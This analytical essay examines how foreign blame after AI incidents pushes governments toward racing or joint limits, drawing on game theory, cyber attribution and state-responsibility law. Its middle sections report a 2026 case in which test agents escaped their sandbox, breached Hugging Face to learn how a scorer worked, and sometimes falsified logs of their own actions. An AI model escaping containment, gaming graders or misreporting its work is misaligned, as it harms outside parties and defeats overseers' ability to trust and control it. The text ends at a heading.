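# Foreign blame for AI incidents and the choice between cooperation and rivalry

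## What is claimed about foreign blame after an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own unintended action. Near misses count because they warn of more serious harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that other security-critical sectors already treat precursors to harm as incidents, and recommends the same for AI. Most incidents interest only specialists, but a few draw enough political attention to put new policy on the agenda. These are AI shocks, a term that also covers sudden advances in capability that have the same effect.

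After an AI shock, a government has to settle on an explanation before it can choose a response, and some writers on AI policy think the explanation strongly affects that choice. On this view, if officials conclude that a rival country was responsible, they will compete harder with it. If they conclude that the technology itself is dangerous, they may agree with the same country on limits.

### One blackout, two explanations

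Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computer systems with little supervision, shuts down a regional power grid in January. Hospitals switch to generators, and some people die of cold.

Investigators might find that a rival state's operators gave the agent its instructions. The blackout would then be an attack, and officials would respond with measures such as sanctions and retaliation. AI policy would soon change too. The government could tighten export controls, which legally restrict sending chips, software or models to named countries or buyers. It could also start racing, which means speeding up its own AI development and accepting more risk to stay ahead of the rival. Anyone who proposed slowing down the country's own laboratories that winter would struggle to win support.

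Investigators might instead find that nobody ordered the blackout. The grid company had asked the agent to balance the load, and the agent switched off substations because of a flaw in its training. Laboratories in several countries train their agents in much the same way, so any of them could have produced the same blackout. On this view, called the shared-hazard reading, the event shows a danger in the technology that could have arisen in any country developing it. Export controls do little about a flaw that exists at home too, and racing leaves less time to fix it. Safety standards look sensible, and perhaps so do joint limits, which are restrictions on AI development or use that rival states accept together, with or without verification.

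*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes joint limits that would halt dangerous advances in capability and preserve access to current, safe applications. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such cooperation reduces both the dangers of advanced AI and the danger that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. Leading states that understood the risks of a race would therefore have good reason to cooperate. Game theorists call a situation like this an assurance game. Each side prefers mutual restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so, and an accusation of sabotage damages that expectation.

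The rivals are usually the United States and China. According to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, the two countries lead in AI and increasingly treat the most advanced systems as both a strategic asset and a security risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the race as a contest between two equal players and uses the US-China race as its real-world case, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be part of the race.

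The United States and China are already quick to blame each other over AI. Reuters reported that in 2026 US officials accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another and can copy part of its ability. The Treasury secretary warned of possible sanctions, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese firms were using advanced American chips illegally. The accusation against Moonshot was about copying, and nobody had been harmed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) remarked that Washington and Beijing had spent a week in July arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the more important news was that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

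### The claim in four steps

The thesis describes four linked steps after an AI incident. Investigators identify the source of the harm, officials and the public infer whether anyone intended it, the government chooses a remedy, and the accused state responds.

Identifying the source of an AI incident begins with causal attribution, which means finding what caused it, such as a system, a fault or a person. Foreign attribution is the further conclusion that responsibility lies with another state or with actors it shelters or directs. A government that reaches this conclusion then makes a separate political choice about whether to name the responsible state openly, which is called public attribution.

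Intent is harder to infer, because an agent's logs can show what it did without showing what anyone intended. Chinese analysts worry about this as much as American ones. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that where trust is low, "what is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent". It adds that the speed of AI systems gives governments less time to check.

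A government that blames another state for an AI incident can impose export controls quickly and on its own, but it can set joint limits only if the state it has just accused agrees. This difference is unrelated to the merits of either remedy.

The accused state may then deny the charge, retaliate, or speed up its own AI programme because it now expects hostility. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the idea to a race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It argues that a state can run such a race without serious risk of great-power conflict only if its adversaries do not grasp the stakes, if they think they can win, or if the work stays secret.

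The thesis requires all four steps to happen, so the full sequence can be less likely than not even if each step is probable. For illustration, if each step went as the thesis expects four times in five, all four would do so in about 41 per cent of cases.

### Changing the suspect in an exercise

The closest thing to a direct test is a crisis exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025, with different players each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened. Current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that the attacker had not been identified.

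The players' preferred response depended on who was responsible. If China had done it, they said, it was an act of war, and the United States should move to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking its close collaboration.

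In the exercise's second round, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were to blame. Players in all four runs then said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They also wished the two governments had already set up a back channel on rogue AI. This would be an incident channel, an agreed route for two governments to warn or question each other about an AI incident.

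This is decent evidence that beliefs about the source change the preferred remedy, at least among American security professionals in a tabletop exercise. It is weaker evidence for the thesis as a whole. The exercise gave players a certainty about the culprit that real investigators may never have, and the Chinese government took no part. Even when players learned that a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted an emergency lockdown with China rather than joint limits. In every run, some of them also wanted plans for developing AI cyberdefences quickly, so they treated cooperating with a rival and building faster as compatible. Players were ready to harden critical infrastructure and isolate suspect data centres whoever was responsible.

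Countries can also race without blaming anyone. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report on a different scenario, found that players wanted a more aggressive American response if they thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would favour whoever got it first. Tan reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. In his model, a limited disaster doesn't change the benefit of winning, so the race continues, and it speeds up if each side believes its own system is safer than its rival's.

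### Does clear attribution help or hurt?

Supporters of the kind of halt that MIRI proposes gave the thesis its clearest recent statement in 2026, when they asked which events could serve as warning shots. A warning shot is an event, often harmful but survivable, that pushes governments to prevent something worse. They argue that a useful one must meet several conditions, including that people see AI as a cause and turn their anger against further AI development. An AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure would probably meet the first of these, since attackers already use AI. It would be less likely to meet the second if an adversary of the United States launched it, because it would probably come during a larger crisis, when few people have attention to spare for the hazards of AI. Backlash that might otherwise fall on AI would fall on the adversary.

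That is plausible, but it is a forecast about a hypothetical attack. It is also narrower than the thesis, because it covers a deliberate strike during a geopolitical crisis and not a rival's accident in quieter times. The same analysis also predicts that much of the backlash would disappear even if no rival were involved, because governments would respond to AI-enabled attacks by buying AI-enabled defences.

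*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, doubts that politicians need a disaster before they act. It argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, and that leaders who realise their own lives are at stake will take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. If so, fear of foreigners need not outweigh fear of AI. The essay's best comparison is with nuclear weapons. After 1945, Washington and Moscow both said they wanted complete disarmament and disagreed only about the details. But they never disarmed completely, so the example is weak evidence that shared fear leads to cooperation.

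The opposing claim comes from history. A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19 found that shocks seem more likely to produce international agreements under five conditions:

- A body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists.
- The evidence about what caused the harm is unambiguous.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political incentives point the same way.
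- A workable solution is ready.

Four well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, and the conditions overlap. Still, the list includes clear attribution as a help and the continuing dispute over the origin of COVID-19 as a hindrance. How can clear attribution help agreements if blaming a rival prevents them?

"Attribution" covers several findings. The historical comparison is about causal attribution. The backlash argument also requires people to see AI as a cause, but it adds foreign attribution and an inference of hostile intent. Western governments could trace the Chernobyl fallout to a rival's reactor without supposing that the rival meant harm. Whether better investigation of AI incidents would more often clear rival states or implicate them is an open empirical question.

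### Crossing origin with intent

Where the event originated and whether anyone intended it are therefore separate questions. Policy scholars have long sorted problems by intent. *Developing Causal Stories* describes the political scientist Deborah Stone's distinction between accidental causes, which are nobody's fault, and intentional ones, in which someone knowingly did harm. Her other types are mechanical and inadvertent causes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) likewise sorts AI crises by six properties, one of which is whether some actor deliberately aimed at the outcome. Country of origin is not among the six, so the table below adds it. Each cell gives the remedies that would seem natural, though governments may not choose them.

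| Origin | Hostile | Negligent | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Prosecution; tighter access to models | Liability; licensing | Safety standards; a case for joint limits |
| Friendly foreign | Police cooperation; shared intelligence | Pressure on the ally's regulator | Common standards; technical help |
| Rival | Sanctions; export controls; racing; retaliation | Demands for redress; export controls or new duties to warn | Incident channel; joint limits, if people believe it was an accident |

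The thesis is strongest when a hostile rival is to blame. Negligence by a rival is the hardest case to predict, because a government could treat it as recklessness that deserves punishment or as a failure its own laboratories might repeat.

A single incident can involve both a foreign rival and a domestic company. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) includes a case in which a group linked to China used Claude Code, a tool from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. For the United States, the operators were linked to a rival, but the model came from a domestic firm. The reverse can happen with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. A local criminal could use a Chinese one, for example. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face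 hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that experts expected easily manipulated open models, especially Chinese ones, to match the Hugging Face breach within months. Rivals can also affect how allies respond to an incident together. One choice listed in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* is whether to keep threat intelligence within a small trusted group or share it widely, including with potential adversaries.

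Governments seldom get to weigh all nine cells calmly, because politicians and their critics compete from the start to explain a crisis in ways that suit the policies they already favour, as Boin, 't Hart and McConnell described in *Crisis exploitation*. Boin and 't Hart (2022) argue in *From Crisis to Reform?* that the winning account shapes the prospects for change. A government that has told voters a rival switched off their heating will struggle to explain why it now wants to restrain its own laboratories.

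## How an AI incident is traced to a company or a state

Before a government can fairly blame a rival for an AI incident, investigators have to answer five questions, roughly in this order:

1. Was an AI system involved?
2. Which model was it?
3. Who ran it?
4. Did anyone intend the harm?
5. Is a state responsible?

Tracing an AI incident involves separate questions, such as which model did the damage and who was running it. Different people hold the evidence for each, and answering one may not help much with the next. Investigators can identify the exact model and still not know who was running it.

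The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, is probably the best-documented case. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat. The public learned of the break-in five days before it learned that the agents were OpenAI's.

### Five days without a culprit

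OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates of the steps that outsiders could not see at the time. The last entry below comes from a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents reach the internet and, from 11 July, compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
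| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | An AI agent did it, but nobody could name the model or its operator |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affects its own data | No change |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to strange behaviour in a test run, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face | No change |
| 20 July | The two companies compare records and find a match | No change |
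| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | The company, and one of the models |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside researchers publish separate reports | A detailed account |
| 16 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as May | An earlier start than the public had thought |

The match on 20 July required records from both companies. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

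OpenAI was responsible for the breach, but its message of 17 July asked whether it was a victim. That day it could have sincerely denied any part in the attack, even though the denial would have been false. Governments tend to treat a false denial as a sign of guilt, but a laboratory that has lost track of its agents may not know what they did.

Before the attack was traced, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the model might be either a commercial one whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an open-weight one with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong. On 20 July the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that it had caught the attack before "the initiating humans were put in the loop", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, but no human had ordered an attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind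 internal breach* (2026) noted the same day that the company had not publicly attributed the attack.

None of these three accounts named a country as a suspect. China came up often, but as the source of the model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the attack. The closest thing to an accusation was a thread on a different subject, a Chinese open-weight model, which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on 17 July. He predicted that people would notice the danger of such models when an agent "escaped from a Chinese lab". Afonin (2026), in *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, called the timing of the thread and the breach a coincidence.

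The episode therefore does not support the idea that people blame a foreign rival whenever the source of an incident is unknown. But it was a mild test, because the damage was limited, nobody was hurt, and the source was unknown for less than a week.

### Identifying the system

The victim usually has the first evidence that an AI system was involved. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events and recognised an autonomous agent from the many thousands of actions taken over a weekend across many short-lived computing environments. A victim could mistake ordinary scripts, which are also fast, or a team of people using AI tools for an agent. It might also mistake an agent that worked slowly for a person.

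Identifying the model is harder, because the victim can see what the agent did but not which model was running it. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it did not know which model was involved. The model's developer can identify it from its own records of prompts, outputs and test runs, if it has kept them and is willing to check.

Even then, the full answer may emerge gradually. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable "pre-release model". The company's president, Greg Brockman, then told Fortune (2026) that these two were only the ones the company had mentioned. A week after the admission, OpenAI said the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In its August report, OpenAI said that two models were involved and that the prototype had done most of the work.

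Developers' logs also have a weakness new to AI incidents, because the agents may tamper with them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI tests on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. In roughly 7 per cent of those they evaluated, the agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications were small and meant to fool an automated scorer rather than an investigator, but an investigator who trusted every line would still have made some mistakes.

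The three researchers also had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and so much text to read that they delegated much of it to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, although they reported that, apart from redactions they flagged, it had cut nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. That seems right, because a foreign government would have little reason to accept a developer's word about its own accident.

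### Why a Chinese model does not mean a Chinese attacker

Once investigators have identified the model, they need to find out who was using it. If it ran on the developer's servers, the developer may have the prompts, account details, payment records and network addresses. These are good leads, but attackers can steal accounts, buy access through resellers and connect through rented machines in a third country.

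If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, there is no provider to ask, and the developer will know no more about the user than the victim does. The model may also come from a different country than the organization using it. When Hugging Face, an American company, responded to the attack on its systems, American companies' models refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own hardware.

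Chinese open-weight models are also so widely used that finding one in an incident is weak evidence of who was responsible. They made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American models, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which summarises Hugging Face's data.

An invented example shows how little an investigator learns. Suppose the starting suspicion that a Chinese state group carried out an attack is 20 per cent, and forensic work then shows that the attacker used a Chinese open-weight model. Suppose too that 60 per cent of such groups would use one, and 40 per cent of all other plausible attackers. By Bayes' rule the suspicion rises to

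(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27,

or 27 per cent. The finding is worth having, but it would be reckless to impose sanctions on the strength of it. The converse mistake is just as easy, as with the China-linked group that used Claude Code.

Knowing which model was used helps to identify the user when very few people have that model. Only OpenAI was supposed to have the prototype in the Hugging Face case, so evidence of its use would have pointed to OpenAI or to someone who had stolen it.

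A confession can settle who ran the system, as it did here, but it is less reliable about everything else because whoever confesses chooses the wording. OpenAI correctly said in its July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but according to its later timeline, this happened on 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face ended. Axios reported that people familiar with the investigation had told Reuters that the FBI heard about the breach before OpenAI noticed it. Confessions can also be false, since hacking groups sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out.

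### Three layers of cyber attribution

Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks have worked on these problems for decades. In the standard account, *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that investigators reduce uncertainty on three layers, each of which needs different skills. They reject the common view that attribution is a technical puzzle which forensic evidence either solves or doesn't.

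- **Technical** (they call it tactical): how did the intrusion work? Analysts study the code, the point of entry and the traces left behind.
- **Operational**: what was the attacker doing, and what did it take? Analysts combine the forensics with other intelligence to judge the attacker's skill, resources, preparation and aims.
- **Strategic**: who is responsible, why did they do it, and what does it mean? Senior officials test the analysts' case and decide how sure they need to be.

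Work on one layer of attribution informs work on the others. A sceptical minister may send analysts back to the forensic evidence, and a change in the political situation may give them a clue about where to look. Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution "is what states make of it", meaning that the result depends on how much time, skill and political will a government puts into it.

Attribution of cyber attacks succeeds more often than its reputation suggests. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff calls the process tedious but notes that those responsible for a lot of significant cyber activity have now been named, often because governments and private companies worked together.

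In the Hugging Face case, the technical layer consisted of the attack log and the matching credentials. In hindsight, the operational layer made a company testing its own models' hacking ability an obvious suspect. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from such tests, according to a later account reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A criminal would struggle to sell those datasets, and a spy would have looked for more valuable material. The strategic layer mattered little because OpenAI admitted responsibility and no foreign government was involved.

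That layer would matter far more in a dispute between rivals, and it depends heavily on motive. States that use cyberattacks to coerce others tend to reveal who they are, because the victim has to know whose demands to meet. It is less clear how to attribute an attack when the attacker has no demands or political motive.

### Harm that nobody ordered

Rid and Buchanan wrote about matching an offender to an offence, but when autonomous agents carry out an attack, there may be no offender in the usual sense. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during the tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. No person chose that target. The attack grew out of the agents' joint effort to trick the scorer that marked their work.

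To establish intent, investigators look for the instructions the agents received, the settings their operators chose, the agents' recorded reasoning and the operators' messages. If the operator is a foreign government, intelligence services may have intercepted conversations or have a human source. Otherwise the operator holds nearly all the evidence and has the most to lose from it. The recorded reasoning also takes work to interpret. OpenAI said in July that its models had broken in to get the test solutions, but after reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

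People can also agree on the facts and disagree about whom to blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quoted Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that, as far as anyone could tell, the system "did this hack all by itself". Both have a point, because nobody at OpenAI chose the target, but OpenAI did choose to run the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. When an alert on 27 June led its staff to unexpected activity in an earlier run, they advised that there was no need to stop it. It is fair to ask whether that was negligent, but it certainly wasn't hostile.

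Schneier compares the breach with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet after a graduate student, Robert Morris, released it in 1988. He asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the American computer crime law used to convict Morris. The comparison is useful, but the cases differ on intent. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 because he had meant to get into other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. OpenAI had not meant its agents to enter anyone else's computers.

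In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that defence planning deals with human adversaries and overlooks AI systems that act on their own, which might be impossible to deter. They also list the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail.

Because an AI agent can cause harm without an order, a government that ordered an attack can claim that its agent malfunctioned. A government whose agent really did malfunction will say the same thing, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Access to the logs would distinguish the two cases, but a secretive state is unlikely to grant a rival that access during a crisis.

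### When the law holds a state responsible

Even if investigators identify the person or company that operated the AI, they must still establish whether the government of the operator's country is responsible. The standard rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for the conduct of private people only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own.

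The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" strictly. The United States financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but in 1986 the court declined to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 an international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of overall control, but the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007.

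A government is not responsible for a company's runaway AI agent merely because the company is based on its territory or received its money. An AI agent is not a legal person, so lawyers would probably examine the conduct of whoever deployed it. If a military laboratory was running the agent, the laboratory's conduct is the state's conduct. Whether the state had broken the law would then depend on the particular rule, and some rules do not require intent. No court has yet tested any of this on an autonomous agent.

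The strict test also gives states a reason to act through non-state groups. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how governments can hide their role in an attack by delegating it to such groups, and warns that gaps in international law may make the sponsors harder to bring to justice. Investigators would need evidence of orders, payments or shared staff to prove control, and that evidence usually comes from intelligence that a government is reluctant to publish.

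A weaker duty applies to harm that a state did not cause. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court said that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm but not to succeed. Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. A United Nations group of experts included a version of it in a 2015 report, but only as a voluntary norm.

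If the victim in July had been a French company, France could hardly have accused the US government of knowingly tolerating the attack, since OpenAI itself did not make the connection until a week after it ended. A second incident of the same kind would be harder to excuse, because the US government would by then have known of the danger.

If the harm is grave enough to count as an armed attack, these distinctions can affect whom the victim state may lawfully use force against. Mejia (2014) explains that a state may use force in self-defence against another state for the acts of non-state actors if the law attributes those acts to that other state. He adds that the victim state may also strike the non-state actors directly when the host state is unable or unwilling to stop them, though many governments dispute that doctrine.

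### Deciding before the evidence is in

Investigators solved the Hugging Face case quickly because both companies were American and already in touch, and because OpenAI had preserved the relevant files and chose to confess. Hardly any of these conditions would hold if a Chinese laboratory's agent had broken into an American company, or the reverse. The two sides would need an incident channel even to compare records, and each would wonder whether the other was using the exchange to learn about its defences.

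Officials can face political pressure to respond before an incident has been traced. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates. Senior officials suspected Iraq. Later that month, the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in California, whose mentor was a young man in Israel. If officials had needed to respond in the first few days, the timing and the route would both have pointed to the wrong country.

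Those clues misled by accident, but an attacker can also plant them. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its developers had included features that resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery within weeks, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. AI makes some false flags easier. An attacker who expects investigators to confuse a model's origin with its user's nationality can download a Chinese model and leave it for them to find. Because evidence can be planted, a guilty state can also dismiss real evidence as fake.

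Some incidents may never be traced to their source. If someone runs an open-weight model on rented machines, wipes them and makes no demands, investigators may have no provider's log, no confession and no clear motive to work from. Officials will then only be able to estimate who was probably responsible, and the two governments may reach different estimates.

How much attribution matters depends on the remedy. Hugging Face closed the holes in its systems, replaced its credentials and rebuilt the affected machines before it knew who had attacked it, and a government can order the same kind of repairs without naming anyone. But to impose sanctions or retaliate, a government has to decide who was responsible. If it acts on an early guess and the evidence later points elsewhere, it has to publicly withdraw the accusation or keep defending a finding its own investigators no longer believe.

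## How a belief about the source changes the choice between limits and racing

A government that has to respond before investigators finish must guess both what happened and whether its rival would keep to joint limits, because those limits are worth having only if the rival keeps them. The culprit's identity matters to this choice mainly as a clue to whether the rival would cheat.

A small assurance game shows how strong a clue about an incident's source has to be to change a government's choice between limits and racing. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real government.

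### Three numbers and a threshold

Two governments each decide whether to keep joint limits or race. For one of them, the results are:

- It gains b if both governments keep the limits.
- It loses s if it keeps the limits while the rival races.
- It gets 0 if it races, whatever the rival does.

The government thinks the rival will race with probability q. On average, keeping the limits is worth (1 − q) × b − q × s, and racing is worth 0. The government therefore accepts limits when

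q ≤ b ÷ (b + s).

If b is 4 and s is 6, the threshold is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A government that puts q at 0.3 accepts limits, which are worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 to it.

Then an AI agent blacks out a region, and investigators find evidence that is 3.5 times as likely if the rival is hostile as if it isn't. Assume for now that the rival would race if it is hostile and not otherwise. The odds that it would race were 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 1.5, so q rises to 0.6. Limits are now worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −2, and the government races. It values mutual restraint as much as before, but it now thinks the rival will probably race.

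Suppose the investigators instead find a flaw that any laboratory's agent might have. This shared-hazard reading makes racing look more likely to end in disaster, so mutual restraint becomes more valuable. If b rises to 9, the threshold rises to 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6. The government's original q of 0.3 is well below that, so it prefers limits.

Verification changes s, because a government that kept the limits would lose less before it could respond if inspectors exposed cheating early. With s at 2 and b back at 4, the threshold is about 0.67, so the government would still keep the limits even under hostile blame, but only narrowly.

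| Situation | b | s | q | Threshold | Value of limits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.0 | Limits |
| Evidence of a hostile rival | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | −2.0 | Racing |
| Shared-hazard reading | 9 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 4.5 | Limits |
| Evidence of a hostile rival, with verification | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 | Limits |

Foreign blame favours racing because it raises the expected chance that the rival will cheat, while fear of the technology favours limits because it makes them more valuable. One incident can have both effects. If a hostile rival attacks with an AI system that alarms everyone, the value of limits (b) might be 9 and the chance of cheating (q) 0.6, and the government would be exactly indifferent between limits and racing.

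The government accepts limits as long as the odds that the rival will race are no more than b ÷ s. At the starting numbers, those odds are 0.43 and the threshold is 0.67, so the government will switch to racing if it sees evidence about 1.6 times as likely to come from a hostile rival as from one that isn't hostile. Verification raises the required ratio to about 4.7. A government close to its threshold can therefore switch from limits to racing on evidence too weak for any court to accept.

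An investigation can also lower suspicion. Suppose investigators would find the incriminating evidence 70 per cent of the time if the rival were hostile and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't, again a ratio of 3.5. They would find it in 35 per cent of cases, and q would rise to 0.6. In the other 65 per cent, q would fall to about 0.14. The average is still 0.3, as Bayes' rule requires, so a government has no reason to expect beforehand that an inquiry will, on average, make the rival look worse.

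The assumption that hostile rivals race is too strong, because a state can hack its enemies and still want limits on a technology that frightens it. Suppose half of hostile rivals and a fifth of non-hostile ones would race, and the government initially sees a one-in-three chance that its rival is hostile. Its q is again 0.3, but the same evidence now raises it only to 0.39, and limits remain narrowly the better choice. So whether blame justifies racing depends on how well an attack predicts cheating on an AI agreement, which is a quite different kind of misconduct.

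### When racing is dangerous too

A payoff of 0 for racing is convenient but unrealistic. A government that races may win, lose or cause a disaster, and the result depends partly on what the rival does.

If racing against a restrained rival were worth, say, 5 to the government and mutual limits were worth 4, it would race however much it trusted the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and foreign blame makes no difference because the government would race anyway. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon show how the first game can become the second. By Tan's account, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of building AGI first.

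*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a similar change numerically. Two states each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its chance of winning, but a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. If the harm would be low enough, both states race. If it would be high enough, each state pauses even if its rival races. At levels in between, called the "Trust" world, each state pauses only if it expects the other to.

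Their equations can be used to calculate how much trust that takes. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the Trust world covers catastrophes between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Within that range, a state that fears a catastrophe more needs much less trust to pause. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, a state will pause only if it puts the chance of the rival racing below about 21 per cent. That threshold rises to about 52 per cent if the catastrophe would be three times as bad, and to about 80 per cent if it would be five times as bad.

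The model assumes that states choose once and treat the cost as known. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may hold different beliefs about the cost and play domestic political games at the same time. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear the technology is weaker than their algebra, because it comes mostly from open letters, polls and summits.

Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, two states decide when to deploy a powerful AI. If it is unsafe, both suffer the disaster, even if only one deployed it. Each state compares what it gets by deploying first with what it gets by following. The harm from the disaster is the same either way, so making the disaster worse does not make either state wait.

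The simple game can reproduce this. Suppose racing brings a 5 per cent chance of a disaster with a loss of 100, whether one side races or both. By holding back, the government avoids an expected loss of 5, which could raise b from 4 to 9, but only if the rival also holds back. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, so q is close to 1 and the benefit of restraint disappears. But if a second racer adds to the danger, restraint helps even when the rival races. An extra 2 percentage points of risk would cut s from 6 to 4 and raise the threshold to 0.69.

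Fear of disaster encourages restraint only if a state thinks its own restraint would prevent some of the danger. A state seems likely to believe this early in a race, and much less likely to believe it on the last day. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding shared risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

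Tan finds that states race faster when they think their own AI is safer, which is more troubling when an incident starts in a rival country. He calls the extra incentive to deploy first the saviour premium, and calculates it by multiplying the harm from a disaster by the difference in safety. If the harm is 100 and safety is 90 per cent at home and 80 per cent abroad, the premium is 10. When officials blame an accident on a rival's carelessness, the gap they perceive widens, which gives them a reason to race even if nobody suspects an attack. Seeing the accident as a shared hazard leads officials to favour limits only if they accept that their own laboratories could have had the same accident.

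### How the accused government responds

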